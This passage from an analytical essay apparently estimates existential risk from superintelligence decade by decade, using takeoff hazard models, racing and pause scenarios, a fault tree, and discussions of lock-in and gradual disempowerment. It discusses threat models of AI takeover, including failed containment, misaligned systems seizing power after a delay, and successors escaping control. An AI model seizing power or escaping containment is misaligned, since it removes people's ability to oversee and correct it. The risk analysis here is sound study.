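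McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, used this distinction to ask whether a later arrival of superintelligence would be safer. He treated the arrival as a step risk that alignment research can reduce. State risks such as asteroids and nuclear war keep accumulating during a delay, and an aligned superintelligence might have prevented them. Delay therefore reduces total existential risk as long as each extra year of research removes more AI risk than other sources add in that year.

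McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose a figure between Ord's 10%, which allows for decades of future work, and the 90% or more that he thought possible with no alignment work. He guessed that each year of research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about fifty years to solve.

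Natural risks are tiny by comparison, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year, by Ord's estimate. Risks that people create are larger. Subtracting Ord's 10% for AI from his total of one in six leaves about 6.7 percentage points for everything else over the century, or 0.07 points a year. At that rate, waiting would still reduce the total risk even if alignment research were ten times less effective than McAleese guessed. The margin would be smaller if dangers such as engineered pandemics grow quickly.

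On McAleese's line, the conditional risk is 37% for arrival in 2035 and 7% for arrival in 2065. If superintelligence were equally likely to arrive in the 2030s and the 2060s, the 2030s would contribute about five times as much risk. But he had little evidence for a straight line. Research might slow once people have solved the easier problems, or speed up as more people join the field. It might also become more useful close to arrival, when researchers can experiment on systems that resemble superintelligence.

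### Whether later arrival is safer

More time could also let governments train inspectors, companies secure their data centres, and countries learn to verify each other's promises. Like alignment research, these improvements depend on how people use the time, and other changes could make a later arrival more dangerous.

One such change is a hardware overhang, the accumulated computing power that Kokotajlo thought could make a late takeoff extremely fast. More companies and countries may also be able to build superintelligence by then, which would make a race more likely and an agreement harder. A war could have the same effect. People would also spend longer living with AI systems that are dangerous but weaker than superintelligence.

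The risk from a late arrival of superintelligence depends on why it was late. If it arrives in 2060 because governments held it back for thirty years and paid for safety research, it should be much safer than if it had arrived in 2030. If it arrives in 2060 because everyone was missing one idea, safety researchers may have spent those thirty years studying the wrong kind of system, and a laboratory that finds the idea could have far more computing power than anyone has today. A single estimate of the risk of catastrophe given arrival in the 2060s has to average over these cases.

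There is little direct evidence on the question. In the February 2026 survey of 59 leaders, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. In a sample this small, that correlation just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

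The correlation also comes from comparing different people, rather than one person's risk estimates for different arrival dates. The survey had no question about whether AGI would be more dangerous if it came in 2030 than in 2045. Someone who thinks AI progress is easy to speed up and hard to control will give an early date and a high risk, but might give the same high risk for a late arrival. The survey is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's conditional risk should be lower for later arrival dates.

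### A takeoff with a 75% risk

The 75% risk for a full-speed, 18-month takeoff comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. In the same example, if the government caps the risk each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover falls to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

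The authors say this means an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month, with three leading companies. A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which is just under 1% a month when spread over 18 months and three companies. If the caps stretched takeoff to 30 months, the same 40% would imply an average nearer 0.6%. The authors call even 1% enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per aircraft flight-hour.

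They chose these numbers as examples and say they are highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The 75% is for a full-speed takeoff, and it covers a period that ends before superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it. A forecaster should therefore pair it with a date for the Automated Coder and use it only for cases where takeoff is that fast. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord finds an intelligence explosion credible but thinks AI improving itself probably won't start one. On his view, the 75% would apply to a minority of cases at most.

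Gan turned the example into a mathematical model. In the model, capability F rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at expert-dominating AI, and the monthly hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard of operating a system of capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard of each gain in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both hazards for every later system. Developing AI half as fast doubles the time spent at each level, so the total state hazard rises while the total step hazard stays the same. Slower development therefore reduces the risk only if researchers learn enough in the extra time to offset the added state hazard.

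Gan assigns three quarters of the cumulative hazard to the upper half of the capability scale. At full speed, AI covers that half in the last three months, because better AI keeps speeding up the research. The hazard rises from 0.5% a month at the start to 120% a month at the end. If that final rate held for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70%.

Gan models the risk caps as a 12-month pause in capability research at the start of takeoff. Safety research continues during the pause and removes 8.3% of the remaining post-pause hazard each month. After a year, 35.6% of that hazard is left, so the cumulative hazard of the takeoff falls from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% probability of catastrophe.

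The fall from 75% to 40% is built into the model, because Gan chose the 8.3% so that the pause would give the AI Futures Project's 40%. The table separates that group's judgements from Gan's own choices.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Risk at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Risk with caps | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
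| Time a rival would need to catch up | About 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Leading companies | 3 | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| How the caps work | Like a 12-month pause at the start | Gan's assumption |
| Hazard in the second half of the capability scale | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Split between state and step hazard | Half each | Gan's assumption |
| Speed-up of research from better AI | Tenfold by the end | Gan's assumption |
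| Later hazard removed by a month of safety research | 8.3% | Fitted to the 40% |

The result depends most on the last input, the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. If the full-speed risk is still 75%, the same formula gives a risk after the pause of 57% if safety research is half as productive as assumed, 17% if it is twice as productive, and 76% if it achieves nothing. In that last case, the pause raises the risk slightly because it adds a year of exposure.

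The risk during a pause also depends on its timing. Pausing at the start adds little risk because the first systems are fairly weak. Just before the end of a full-speed takeoff, the state hazard alone is 60% a month, so pausing development then would leave a risk of more than 40% in the first month. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, most wants to slow down late in takeoff, when more capable AI can help with alignment and governance. Its proposal could still work if companies stopped using any system they caught misbehaving, since the state hazard comes from operating the system.

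Gan also tests a more ambitious use of the same 12 months. The laboratory spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, that path now takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the laboratory uses the rest for safety. The risk falls to 8%, even when safety research is only 69% as productive as in the main scenario. Every milestone arrives a year late, as it does after the pause that leaves a 40% risk. The result depends on early safety research continuing to work on much more capable systems, a major point of disagreement among alignment researchers.

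### Racing and coordination

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition between three laboratories to the same takeoff model. Each gains commercially from finishing first, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have built. A laboratory that speeds up therefore gets the full benefit of its speed but bears only part of the danger. When the laboratories race, takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. When a common rule sets research spending to maximise their joint gains, takeoff lasts 69 months, and the model's inputs imply a risk of about 6%.

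The 75% and the 18 months are again inputs from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan set the strength of the rivalry so that racing laboratories would complete takeoff in 18 months. The 6% also depends on nearly halting capability research. By the model's formula for arrival dates, stretching takeoff to 69 months means cutting that research from 50% of computing power to about 0.06%. This would delay the finish by 51 months, and the AI Futures Project thinks a foreign rival could catch up in about a year, so the rule would have to bind laboratories in China as well.

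Weaker measures reduce the risk much less in the model. If every laboratory must spend 25% of its computing power on safety but can still race, the risk falls only to 54%. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. More competitors would also make each laboratory race harder, at least if adding them doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given level of research. This supports the worry that a late arrival with many rivals could be more dangerous.

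Coordination can also make late arrival look safer than it is. If an Automated Coder appeared at the start of 2028, racing laboratories would reach superintelligence in mid-2029 with a 75% risk of catastrophe, and coordinated ones in late 2033 with a 6% risk. A forecaster unsure which would happen should give the 2020s a much higher conditional risk than the 2030s, but the difference would come from the agreement to coordinate. The 6% wouldn't apply if the laboratories kept racing and arrived in 2033 only because progress was slower than expected.

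## A worked calculation

A forecaster who has estimated the arrival distribution, the conditional risk and the delay can combine them into a risk for each decade. A catastrophe in the 2040s, for example, could come from a system that arrived in the 2040s or earlier. For each possible arrival decade, we multiply the probability of arrival by the conditional risk, then by the share of the resulting catastrophes that fall in the decade we want. Adding up these products and any residual risk gives the risk for that decade:

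C(d) = Σ [A(a) × R(a) × L(d − a)] + T(d) × r(d)

The sum covers every arrival decade a up to and including d. A(a) is the probability that superintelligence arrives in decade a, and R(a) is the conditional risk if it does. L(d − a) is the share of catastrophes that happen d − a decades after arrival, so L(0) is the share in the arrival decade. T(d) is the probability that superintelligence has arrived and humanity has come through safely, and r(d) is the residual risk per decade in that case. C(d) is a decade contribution, so we can add its values across decades to get a total.

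If the point of no return can come before superintelligence, the sum must also include later arrival decades.

### An example with invented inputs

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving in 2027–2036, 20% in 2037–2046, 10% in 2047–2056 and 10% in 2057–2126, with the remaining 10% for later or never. The forecaster expects safety research to make progress, so the conditional risk of catastrophe falls from 30% for the earliest arrivals to 20%, 15% and 10% for the later periods. Of the catastrophes, 70% happen in the arrival decade, 25% in the next and 5% in the one after. All these figures are invented, and the residual risk is set to zero for now.

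| Arrival | Probability | Conditional risk | Resulting catastrophes | In 2027–2036 | In 2037–2046 | In 2047–2056 | In 2057–2126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 10.5% | 3.75% | 0.75% | 0% |
| 2037–2046 | 20% | 20% | 4% | – | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 2047–2056 | 10% | 15% | 1.5% | – | – | 1.05% | 0.45% |
| 2057–2126 | 10% | 10% | 1% | – | – | – | 1.0% |
| **Total** | 90% | | 21.5% | 10.5% | 6.55% | 2.8% | 1.65% |

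In the first row, a 50% chance of arrival multiplied by a 30% conditional risk gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from a system that arrives in 2027–2036. Of those 15 percentage points, 10.5 (70%) fall in the same decade, 3.75 in the next and 0.75 in the one after. Adding up each column gives the risk for that period.

More than half of the 6.55% risk in 2037–2046 comes from systems that arrived before 2037. A forecaster who counted only new arrivals would put that decade's risk at 2.8%, or at 4% if they also ignored the delay. The last column covers seventy years, so its 1.65% averages about 0.24 percentage points per decade.

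The example assumes that catastrophes from the last group of arrivals all happen before 2127, although some systems that arrived in the 2110s or 2120s would not cause one until later. If arrival is equally likely throughout the seventy years, this assumption adds only about 0.05 points to the total.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table shows how changing a single input affects the example. In the longer-delay case, 30% of catastrophes occur in the decade superintelligence arrives, 40% in the next and 30% in the one after. The later-arrival case swaps the first two arrival probabilities, so superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027–2036 and a 50% chance in 2037–2046.

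| Period | Original | Same conditional risk throughout | Longer delay | Later arrival | With residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 10.5% | 8.4% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 10.5% |
| 2037–2046 | 6.55% | 6.3% | 7.2% | 8.5% | 6.55% |
| 2047–2056 | 2.8% | 3.5% | 6.55% | 3.85% | 2.8% |
| 2057–2126 | 1.65% | 3.3% | 3.25% | 1.95% | 3.9% |
| **Total** | 21.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 18.5% | 23.7% |

If the conditional risk is the same for every arrival date, it must be 23.9% to keep the total at 21.5% (21.5% divided by the 90% chance of arrival before 2127). The first decade's risk then falls to about 8.4%, while the risk after 2056 doubles to 3.3%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the arrival dates and the total but disagree about the coming decade, because only one of them thinks later arrival is safer.

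The longer delay also leaves the total unchanged, but it cuts the first decade's risk by more than half and makes 2037–2046 the most dangerous decade. A delay can lower the total only by pushing catastrophes past the end of the period.

Later arrival lowers the total risk by three percentage points. It moves 30 points of arrival probability from a decade with a 30% conditional risk to one with 20%, a difference of 10 points, and 30% × 10% = 3%. If the conditional risk were the same in every decade, later arrival would change only the timing of the risk.

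The last column adds a residual risk of 0.5% per decade from 2057, which applies only if superintelligence has arrived and humanity has avoided catastrophe. The chance of this is 59.5% at the start of 2057, which is the 80% chance that superintelligence arrives by then minus the 20.5% chance that it arrives by then and leads to catastrophe. Without the residual risk, this chance would rise to 68.5% by the end of 2126. Multiplying its average of about 64% by 3.5% (seven decades at 0.5%) gives roughly 2.2 percentage points. This is a small part of the total risk but more than doubles the risk after 2056. Starting the residual risk in 2037 instead would add another half a point. Gan's takeoff model sets the residual risk to zero.

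The total is most sensitive to the conditional risk for the first decade. Raising that risk from 30% to 40% adds five percentage points to the total, while a ten-point increase in the conditional risk for arrivals after 2056 adds only one.

### One belief behind several inputs

The inputs are rarely independent. Someone who expects fast AI progress may expect superintelligence to arrive early, to be more dangerous because researchers have had less time, and to take over quickly. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and gives these invented figures for the first decade:

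| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 2027–2036 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Conditional risk | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Share of catastrophes in the arrival decade | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Product | 36% | 1% | 10.5% |

The simple averages are the inputs from the original example, so multiplying them gives the same 10.5%. But the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is 36% and a 50% chance that it is 1%, which averages to 18.5%. Averaging the inputs before multiplying them understates the risk by almost half.

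The formula is still correct if the forecaster takes the earlier inputs into account when choosing the later ones. If superintelligence arrives by 2036, there is an 80% chance that progress was fast, so the conditional risk should be 42%, not 30%. If that arrival leads to catastrophe, fast progress is even more likely, so the share in the arrival decade should be 88%. Multiplying 50% by 42% and 88% gives 18.5%. A forecaster choosing the conditional risk should imagine learning that superintelligence had arrived by 2036 and ask what else would probably be true.

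Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If fast progress were safer, perhaps because AI sped up safety research even more than other work, we could swap the two conditional risks in the table. The first decade's risk would then be 6.1%, although the simple averages would still give 10.5%. Barrett and Baum point out that early arrival leaves less time for safety research but might make takeoff easier to contain.

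The number of pairwise correlations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs have ten correlations and ten inputs have forty-five, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts. Even without residual risk, the original example has ten free inputs: four arrival probabilities, four conditional risks and two delay shares, since the third share is whatever remains. It therefore has forty-five correlations, and nobody has the evidence to estimate them all.

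Splitting the forecast into a few scenarios, such as fast and slow progress, is easier. A Bayesian network extends this idea with a diagram of which variables influence which, and a probability for each variable under every combination of its causes. However, Jackson and colleagues warn that the tables of probabilities can grow exponentially. A standard network also can't represent a feedback loop, such as AI speeding up the research that improves AI, without extensions.

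Dependence also matters for ways of surviving. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, Grossi (2025) argues that if we have no reason to favour any particular estimate, the probability of doom is higher than it first appears because of how the layers of protection relate to one another. As a simple illustration, suppose two safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 25% if their failures are independent, but 50% if the same mistake would defeat both.

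### Averaging people's forecasts

Averaging inputs causes the same problem when they come from different people. If one person gives a 90% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036 and a 40% risk of catastrophe if it does, and another gives 10% and 5%, their estimates of the risk from such arrivals are 36% and 0.5%, which average about 18%. Multiplying their average inputs, 50% and 22.5%, gives only about 11%. It is therefore better to calculate each person's risk for each decade first and then average the results.

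The median forecasts for each decade don't always add up to the median forecast for the whole period. Suppose one forecaster puts a 20% risk in the 2030s and none later, another puts 20% in the 2040s and none earlier, and a third puts 2% in each decade. The median is 2% for each decade, which adds up to 4%, but the median total is 20%. The means do add up, at about 7.3% for each decade and 14.7% in total.

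Alex Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that averages make AI look more dangerous than it probably is. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation that put the risk of catastrophe, given AGI, at 15%. Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises into six steps from the invention of AGI to existential catastrophe, here meaning permanent disempowerment by an AI out of human control. He then asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step.

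Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, he picked a random respondent's answer to each step and multiplied the six answers together. Just over half the results were below 3%, though about 5% were 50% or more. To get his headline figure of 1.6%, he converted each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds and converted it back to a probability.

The low results come from the multiplication. If four steps have a probability of 60% each and another has 10%, their product is 1.3%, and even a 100% probability for the last step can't raise it. High answers therefore can't cancel out a single very low one. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

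He took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. Estimates of the average number of civilisations can be huge even if there are probably none. For example, if a coin toss decides between ten billion civilisations and none, the average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone. With AI risk, however, we are averaging probabilities, so the average is the chance of catastrophe. If the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is 18%.

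Commenters on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, made this objection too. One noted that 7.6% of the artificial forecasts put the risk above 35%. If we treat the forecasts as possible worlds, as Bates did, those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which is already more than 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 forecasts is 9.65%. Another commenter pointed out that this mean could be calculated without sampling, by multiplying the average answers to the six questions. Bates tried this and got 9.74%, and he attributed the small difference to missing answers. Random sampling therefore shows how widely the products vary but doesn't lower their mean.

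A few unusually low answers also had a large effect on the headline figure. Removing the lowest 10% of estimates raised it from 1.6% to about 7%. Another commenter pointed out that multiplying six random numbers between 10% and 90% gives about 1.5% on average, so random answers could have produced nearly the same figure.

Bates acknowledged that his method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", since it mixes one person's answer to one question with other people's answers to the rest. When he instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers and took the geometric mean of the odds, he got 2.3%, slightly higher than the 1.6% from mixing answers. But the respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk, averaged the same way, came to 23.2%. Breaking the question into steps therefore lowered the estimate about tenfold, and mixing the answers lowered it only a little more. This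 fits Carlsmith's warning about long chains of premises, though the direct estimates could also be too high.

The choice matters a great deal for a forecast by decade. Bates's survey was about the risk once AGI exists, so we can use his figures as the conditional risk in the original example if we ignore the difference between AGI and superintelligence. With a 90% chance of arrival, the responses of the same 42 people give a total for the century of 1.4% using the 1.6% figure, 8.7% using the arithmetic mean of the artificial forecasts, and 21% using the direct answers.

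Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread. He compared the problem to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, then learning that the risk is 50% if a particular electrician did the wiring and 1% if not. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because the two cases call for very different precautions. This is a good reason to study what makes AI more or less dangerous, but the survey doesn't show how likely each kind of world is. One respondent might think survival is a matter of luck, with an even chance either way, while another might be unsure whether alignment is very easy or nearly impossible. Both would answer 50%, and Bates's method would treat them identically.

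The case for geometric means is stronger when combining experts' opinions than when averaging over one person's uncertainty. They have done well on past questions at forecasting sites, partly because the forecasters used to be underconfident. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, argues for arithmetic means and discusses two experts who give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If one expert is right and we have no idea which, 5.5% is correct. If both have considered the same evidence and each other's arguments, the answer is less clear. For a forecast by decade, using arithmetic means at least guarantees that the probabilities for the decades add up to the total.

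We can combine different models in the same way, by taking a weighted average of their results for each decade. Someone who gives 70% weight to the original example and 30% to a model with a 2% risk in the first decade would put that decade's risk at 0.7 × 10.5% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 8%.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

The formula treats the conditional risk as a single number and gives no reasons for it. Barrett and Baum's 2016 model breaks it down further. It is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which combinations of events could cause a disaster. For a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe in their model, six conditions must all be true:

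1. It is possible for AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build a "seed AI" that can begin the process.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nobody deters it from causing harm.

The first two conditions roughly correspond to the probability of arrival, and the other four to the conditional risk. The match isn't exact, because containment includes stopping an AI before it becomes superintelligent. Suppose the last four conditions have probabilities of 80%, 50%, 80% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Their product is about 30%, the conditional risk for the first decade in the original example. If another ten years of research reduced the chance of failing to give AI safe goals from 50% to 33%, the product would fall to about 20%, the figure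 for the second decade.

Because all six conditions must hold, the tree joins them with an AND gate, where we multiply probabilities. Lower down, the tree has OR gates, where any one event is enough. The AI's goals could be unsafe because nobody tries to make them safe, the theory is wrong, the programmers make a mistake, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

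Barrett and Baum are sometimes unsure whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate. For example, people could try to make an AI's goals safe before takeoff, during it, or both, but it isn't clear whether one successful attempt would be enough. Suppose each attempt has an independent 40% chance of failing. The overall chance of failure is then 16% if one success is enough and 64% if both attempts must succeed. Barrett and Baum mark such gates "AND/OR?" and suggest giving a probability to each possibility. AND and OR gates are also easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write in one sentence that containment fails if either takeoff limits or later containment fails, and in the next that the AI has to get past both.

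The tree also shows where people could intervene. Review boards could stop risky projects or require containment, and safety research could make each kind of goal failure less likely. With the decade formula, a forecaster has to guess how much such measures would change the conditional risk as a whole.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities in 2016. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the model to examine a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. One point in dispute was the fifth condition, whether an AI might develop desirable values by itself. Baum and colleagues found that differences in expert judgement could greatly change the estimated risk.

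The tree has no dates, so it can't be used to divide the risk into decades. It also leaves out any delay between arrival and catastrophe, and any residual risk after a safe arrival. Bates noticed a similar gap in Carlsmith's model. He thinks the model assumes that people build only one AGI, although containing one wouldn't guarantee containing the next. Barrett and Baum also assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, so a system that took power permanently but did no further harm wouldn't count.

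Both methods leave out AI takeovers that don't involve superintelligence, unless the forecaster changes the definition of arrival. They also need the same evidence about how likely safety measures are to fail. A forecaster could estimate the conditional risk for each arrival decade with a separate version of the tree, then use the formula to calculate the probability of catastrophe in each decade. But the tree's probabilities would have to change with the arrival date, and a belief that progress will be fast, for example, could affect several of them.

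## Whether the danger ends after the transition

The worked example used an invented figure for the residual risk, 0.5% per decade from 2057. The real figure depends on whether a world that survives the arrival of superintelligence stays safe afterward.

### Three kinds of late risk

In the version of the example with residual risk, the chance of catastrophe between 2057 and 2126 is 3.9%. One percentage point comes from superintelligence that arrives after 2056, in the long right tail of the arrival distribution. Another 0.65 points come from systems that arrive earlier but cause a catastrophe only after 2056, for instance through delayed betrayal. The other 2.25 points, which are the only residual risk, come from new dangers in a world where superintelligence arrived and went well.

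Good news affects these risks differently. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2035 and the next twenty years are peaceful. The risk from late arrival is gone, and a delayed catastrophe has become less likely, but the residual risk in the following decade is no lower unless people have used the time to make the world safer.

People living at the time might find it hard to tell a delayed catastrophe from a residual one. A catastrophe in 2060 would be delayed if a system that was misaligned from the start seized power, and residual if an aligned system built a misaligned successor by mistake. In the example, there is a 60.15% chance that by the start of 2057 superintelligence has arrived and no catastrophe has followed. That figure includes a 0.65% chance that a catastrophe from the original arrival is still coming, so people in that position face a 1.1% chance of a delayed catastrophe. Their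 residual risk over the next seventy years is 1 − 0.995⁷, or 3.4%.

### Why the danger might end

Anthropic's chief executive sees the arrival of powerful AI as something humanity goes through once. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it a rite of passage, and hopes for a civilisation that reaches adulthood with the risks behind it. For residual risk to be close to zero, that adulthood has to last. The argument that it would last has three premises:

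1. Aligned AI systems can align their successors.
2. A stable order can prevent new threats.
3. Settling space protects humanity from local disasters.

The premise about successors is plausible because the first alignment problem may be the hardest. People have to align a system that is smarter than they are. If they succeed, that system can take over the research, and it only needs to align something a little more capable than itself. It also has a reason to be careful, because a successor with different goals would work against its own. It can refuse to build a successor if it can't find a safe way to do so.

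But each new generation of AI brings its own chance of failure. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing its goals on intact, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 90%, and for fifty it is 61%. Fifty generations might take only a few years if AI does the research. An older system could correct a successor that turned out badly only if it could control something more capable than itself, which is the problem people face now.

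AI companies' leaders don't trust today's systems with this job. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* reproduces a November 2026 statement in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for its Claude models to build their successors without meaningful human supervision or understanding. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement. These doubts don't refute the premise, which is about systems that really are aligned. But people could misjudge whether a system is aligned, and even an aligned system could misjudge its successor.

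In 2023, Christiano estimated a 15% chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build and a 7% chance of takeover by their successors. These figures roughly imply that if the human-built systems don't take over, the chance that a successor does is 7/85, or about 8%. He thought almost all of this risk would come within ten years of powerful AI, so most of it still falls in the decade when powerful AI arrives or the next one.

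For a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover, Christiano raised the 15% to about 50%, and he put the chance of eventual takeover at 80% to 90% if the neglect continued indefinitely. So a world that got past the first systems by luck would still have a 60% to 80% chance of losing control later. These numbers are guesses, and Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition. But the gap between 8% and 60% or more suggests he thinks surviving the first systems gives little protection unless people keep working to prevent takeover.

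An aligned system's refusal to build a dangerous successor may do little to prevent one either. If a competitor is about to build something more capable, the company that owns the system can train another that will comply. The stable order is needed to limit this competition.

### Lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would make extremely stable institutions technically possible. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their replacements have different values or interpret the founders' wishes differently. Software can be copied exactly and checked for errors, so an institution staffed by AGI systems could store a detailed record of its aims in many places and check every important decision against it. If most of the world's economic and military power backed the institution, it could defeat any challenger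 and pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Such an institution could ban unsafe AI research and dangerous weapons, and monitor compliance closely enough to enforce the bans. That would remove most of the remaining risk people usually worry about.

But the argument works equally well for bad aims. If the most powerful governments of 1800 could have fixed their laws for a million years, slavery might still be legal. An order that permanently prevents humanity from correcting a mistake this serious may be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies when it begins. The catastrophe happens on the day the order becomes irreversible, so lock-in can lower the hazard in later decades by adding a large risk to one early decade.

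In the worked example, a residual risk of 0.5% per decade adds up to 3.4% over seven decades. Establishing an institution that would remove all of that risk, but has a 5% chance of locking in something terrible, would increase the total risk up to 2126. If that chance were 2%, it would reduce the total. Over thousands of years, the case for establishing the institution would be stronger because the residual risk would have longer to accumulate.

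A possible compromise is to lock in only a few rules, such as a ban on certain weapons, and leave everything else open to change. I see no obvious reason this couldn't work, but enforcing even a few rules against every future government and AI system takes enormous power. Whoever holds that power also decides what counts as a threat. If people can still overrule the enforcer, they can correct its mistakes but also abolish the protection.

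### Settling space

Settlements beyond Earth would protect humanity from disasters that strike one planet at a time, such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. Suppose three self-sufficient settlements each have an independent 10% chance of being destroyed in a given century. The chance of losing all three is 0.1%. If there is also a 2% chance of a disaster that destroys every settlement at once, the chance of losing all three rises to about 2.1%, and founding more settlements barely lowers it.

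Misaligned AI can reach every space settlement. It needs no air or food, and it can travel as a radio signal to any settlement whose computers will run it. Settlers would probably depend on AI to keep them alive, so they might also bring the problem with them. Distance would slow both an attack and any help. A settlement at the nearest star, more than four light years away, would wait over eight years for a reply from Earth.

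Space settlement is also hard to reconcile with a stable order. Settlements protect one another best when they are independent, but an order that prevents new threats has to control every settlement, or one could build something that endangers the rest. The order could send copies of the same AI to enforce its rules everywhere, but every settlement would then share any flaw in that AI.

Expansion into space could even succeed without people. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Elon Musk describing the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader", his term for a species whose role was to start up the machines. Space settlement is therefore the least useful of the three premises for risk from AI, although it would help against asteroids.

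### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could also lose control after superintelligent AI arrives safely, even if no system seizes it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary incentives could slowly erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. This could happen without a hostile AI or any single dramatic advance.

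The argument relies on the fact that institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers who will obey. This gives ordinary people some power even where they have few rights. If AI can do the work and fight the wars, and its owners pay the taxes, institutions can ignore people much more easily. Losing power in one area then makes losses in others worse, because people with little economic power find it harder to influence the laws that might restore it.

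In *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives his own views, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, describes how this could happen inside a business. Suppose AI systems do a company's research, negotiate its contracts and decide where to invest, and outperform rivals whose human staff use AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have strong reason to stop interfering. If this happens throughout the world economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which people who lose their jobs to AI can no longer afford basic needs. Because no single system causes the harm, much of the remedy the paper proposes involves changing how society uses AI and supports people.

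This process could begin long before superintelligence. It counts as residual risk only if superintelligence has arrived without a catastrophe and people could still have kept control at that point.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The criticism is fair for forecasts that start from today's systems, since a public backlash or an economic crisis might stop progress before superintelligence arrives. It is weaker for residual risk, because superintelligence already exists by then. Disempowerment could continue even if AI never improved again, because companies and governments would keep finding uses for the systems they had.

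Ball thinks believers in disempowerment have overestimated its speed. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that if they had heard five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He conceded that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones. His evidence comes from systems that still need substantial human help, so it bears more on when disempowerment might happen than on whether it will. It is a reason to move some of the risk in a decade-by-decade forecast to later decades.

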